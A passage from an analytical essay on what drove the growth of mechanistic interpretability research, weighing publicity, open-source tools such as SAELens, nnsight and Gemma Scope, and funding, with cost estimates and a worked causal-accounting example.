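Before such libraries existed, researchers wrote their own code to interrupt a model at a chosen step. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, illustrate this with an experiment on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, in which activating three specific neurons makes the model complete "The truth is the" with a word such as "lie" instead of "truth". The intervention takes six lines of code with standard software and three with nnsight.

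Saving three lines of code is a minor benefit, and nnsight is more useful for large models. A model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of memory on specialized chips, so a researcher has to spread it over many machines before starting an experiment. If the researcher adds one setting to the code, nnsight can send the experiment to a shared service called NDIF, where the model is already running. An award from the US National Science Foundation paid for this work. It is one of the few clear cases of government funding for the field's tools.

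Most researchers were using smaller models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers on open-weight models and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 still studied models scoring below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test where guessing scores 25%. They suggest that engineering difficulties kept researchers from using better models. Researchers may also have preferred small models because they are easier to explain. Either way, the release of powerful open-weight models can't have been necessary for most of this work, because much weaker models were enough.

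TransformerLens is the most plausible cause independent of the publicity. Its entry in Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, dates the project to August 26, 2022, more than a year before *Towards Monosemanticity*. Beginners could run experiments with it in a web browser on Google's free computers, without buying anything. Growth in matching preprints rose from 17% in 2022 to 54% in 2023, which is consistent with an effect of the library. But with so few papers, a change of that size could easily be due to chance, and ChatGPT, released three months after TransformerLens, could also have contributed.

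There is little evidence about how many people used the tools. Ecosyste.ms' *sae-lens* entry lists 2,577 downloads of SAELens in one month of mid-2024, and its *pypi.org "sparse-autoencoders" keyword* listing shows 16,800 in a month by April 2025. Downloads therefore rose 6.5-fold in under a year, much faster than the number of papers grew. However, the first figure comes from about two months after the library's release, when any successful tool would be growing quickly. Automated tests and online notebooks also download a library again each time they run, so one busy user can generate hundreds of downloads.

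In April 2025, SAELens had 87 times as many monthly downloads as a rival library called dictionary-learning, but only 1.2 times as many stars on GitHub, the site where most programmers share code. Users star a project to bookmark it. Dictionary-learning had been available through the download service for just two months, so many of its users had probably copied the code directly from GitHub.

Counting papers that name a tool would be more useful than either measure. An analyst could search the full texts of the field's preprints for the five names, then compare authors' first papers in the field with papers by established researchers. If first papers used the tools much more often, the tools probably made it easier to enter the field. If both kinds of paper used them equally often, the tools may mainly have saved time for people who would have done the research anyway.

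### One project with and without Gemma Scope

Suppose a graduate student wants to trace how Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google, names the capital of the state that contains a given city. The student needs sparse autoencoders for the whole model to find which features are active at each of its 42 layers, and then to suppress those features one at a time to see whether the answer changes.

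Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, give enough detail to estimate the cost of making them. To train one autoencoder, the team recorded the model's internal values while it read about 8 billion tokens, or pieces of text. For a single location in the model, this took up about 100 tebibytes of disk space, enough to fill about 110 one-terabyte drives. One of their larger autoencoders could process 4,096 tokens in 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's specialized chips, so training it would take

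(8,000,000,000 / 4,096) × 0.045 seconds ≈ 88,000 seconds,

or just over 24 hours.

The team trained autoencoders at three locations in each layer, 126 in all. Training one autoencoder at each location in turn on the same eight chips would take about 128 days if each location took as long as the first. Storing all the recordings at once would take more than 12,000 tebibytes. The student would also have to build the system that feeds data to the chips and repeat some of the training to find good settings.

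With Gemma Scope, the student can download trained autoencoders for free. Google's *Smaller, Safer, More Transparent* pointed readers to Neuronpedia, where they could explore the features without writing code. The student might find candidate features in an afternoon and test them over the next week. Google DeepMind trained the autoencoders once for everyone, using over 20% of the computing power OpenAI used to train GPT-3 and storing about 20 pebibytes of data.

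This saving doesn't translate directly into extra papers, because few students would have attempted the 128-day version. Without Gemma Scope, the student would probably have asked the same question about GPT-2, a small 2019 model for which others had already shared autoencoders. The release would then have changed which model the student studied and how interesting the result was, but not whether a paper appeared. It would have added a paper only if the student would otherwise have chosen a different field.

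Other projects have built on Gemma Scope, which is some evidence that it was useful. Anthropic's public circuit-tracing tools use its components to produce diagrams for one of the Gemma models. In December 2025, Google DeepMind released a larger version that covered every size of Gemma 3 and took about 110 petabytes of storage, according to *Gemma Scope 2* (2025). The team released it despite having given fundamental research on such tools a lower priority, as *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* acknowledges.

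### Why the causes resist separation

An analyst would ideally find a tool released in a year with little publicity, or a burst of publicity with no new tool or funding near it. But most of the important dates fall close together, except those of TransformerLens and the 2021 grants.

| Period | Publicity | Tools | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | *Towards Monosemanticity* | nnsight's first release, around this month | – |
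| March to August 2024 | *Scaling Monosemanticity* and Golden Gate Claude | Neuronpedia's programming interface, SAELens, Gemma Scope | Goodfire's seed round |
| March to May 2025 | Anthropic's circuit papers and Amodei's essay | Neuronpedia's source code, Anthropic's circuit-tracing tools | Open Philanthropy's call closes, Goodfire's Series A |
| December 2025 to February 2026 | MIT Technology Review's list | Gemma Scope 2 | Goodfire's Series B |

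The clearest rise in the field's share of conference papers came at ICLR 2025, whose deadline was October 1, 2024. By then, SAELens and the rebuilt Neuronpedia had been available for several months, and nnsight for nearly a year. These tools could explain the rise just as well as Golden Gate Claude could. Gemma Scope had been out for only about two months, so it could have helped with few of those papers.

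Some papers may also have required both publicity and tools. Researchers outside Anthropic couldn't repeat the Golden Gate experiment on Claude because the company doesn't release Claude's parameters. Someone inspired by the demonstration had to work on an open-weight model, and might have given up without a library or a ready-made autoencoder. But a free tool is no use to people who have never heard of the field. If a paper required both, removing either would have prevented it, so neither was the sole cause.

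Some of the clustering comes from a shared source, Anthropic. The company took part in Goodfire's Series A, and Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* quotes Amodei calling mechanistic interpretability one of the best bets for making AI systems understandable. Amodei's essay followed six days later. On May 29, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) cited the essay as a reason to release the software. The essay is unlikely to have caused either the investment or the tools, since both must have been in preparation before it. All three more plausibly came from Anthropic's belief that the research mattered.

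### When publicity brings the money

In other cases, publicity may have helped to produce the grant or the tool. Neuronpedia is the best-documented example, but it is ambiguous. In *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, Lin (2025) recounts that the site began in summer 2023 as a reference for GPT-2's neurons and included a game in which players wrote more than 10,000 explanations of what neurons respond to. In early 2024, Lin closed the game and turned the site into a service for researchers.

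The new Neuronpedia site was built around sparse autoencoders, which Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* had made prominent a few months before. *Announcing Neuronpedia* credits Anthropic with the original design of the site's feature displays, which another researcher had reproduced as free software. The Long-Term Future Fund funded a year of the work. Without *Towards Monosemanticity*, the grant would probably have funded something different, so what Neuronpedia later made possible is partly due to that paper.

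This may not trace back to the paper's publicity. Lin was already working on interpretability before October 2023, and credits the new direction to Joseph Bloom, who was then studying sparse autoencoders at MATS under Neel Nanda. Specialists like these would have read the paper even if no blog or newspaper had mentioned it. Here the method seems to have mattered far more than the publicity.

Goodfire's seed round came three months after Golden Gate Claude, so investors may have heard of the field that way, but the company's founders did not. Its chief scientist, Tom McGrath, had earlier started Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. The press release also gave business need as a reason for the investment, citing a McKinsey survey in which 44% of business leaders reported at least one harmful result from unintended model behavior. Like Khanbayov and Kurban's explanation for the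 research itself, this reason is based on language models and would hold even if Golden Gate Claude had never gone online.

### How the treatment of funding changes the result

An analyst has to decide whether to subtract grant-funded papers, and this choice can more than double the measured effect of publicity. In an invented example, a field publishes 220 papers in the year of interest. Comparison topics suggest that it would have published 130 without the publicity or a set of new grants, which leaves 90 papers to explain. The grants paid for 40 of them, and for simplicity the example assumes that publicity accounts for the other 50.

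Let *q* be the fraction of the 40 grant-funded papers that exist only because publicity persuaded the funder to give. The effect of publicity is then

*E* = 50 + 40*q*

and the number of papers without publicity, *Y*₀, is 220 − *E*.

| What the funder would have done without the publicity | *q* | Effect of publicity, *E* | Papers without publicity, *Y*₀ | Increase due to publicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
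| Made all the same grants | 0 | 50 | 170 | 29% |
| Made half of them | 0.5 | 70 | 150 | 47% |
| Made none of them | 1 | 90 | 130 | 69% |

Funding is only a rival cause in the first row and only an intermediate cause in the last. Subtracting the 40 papers in the last row would therefore omit almost half of publicity's effect.

The calculation gets harder if some papers needed both causes. Suppose the funder had decided on all the grants before the publicity, but 20 of the 40 papers came from newcomers whom the publicity attracted, and the funder could not have found anyone else to hire. Removing the publicity would remove 70 papers, and removing the grants would remove 40. These effects add up to 110 papers, more than the 90 to be explained, because the 20 papers that needed both causes are counted twice. A statement such as "publicity caused 60% of the growth and funding 40%" can be correct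 only if no paper needed both.

For grants from the 2021 call, *q* is zero. For later grants, funders' records would be the best evidence. They could show when staff first discussed a grant, whether staff had planned the budget before a publicity moment, and whether the applicant was already working on the subject. Open Philanthropy described its 2025 call as partly an experiment to learn how much demand there was for funding, so it had a reason to track who applied.

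Those records could also show how much research the money itself produced. Some applicants must have just missed getting a grant while others with nearly the same ratings received one. Comparing the two groups' papers over the next two or three years would estimate the effect of funding among people who were equally aware of the field and interested in it. This comparison would leave out anyone publicity had never reached, but it would replace the invented 40 in the calculation with a measured number.
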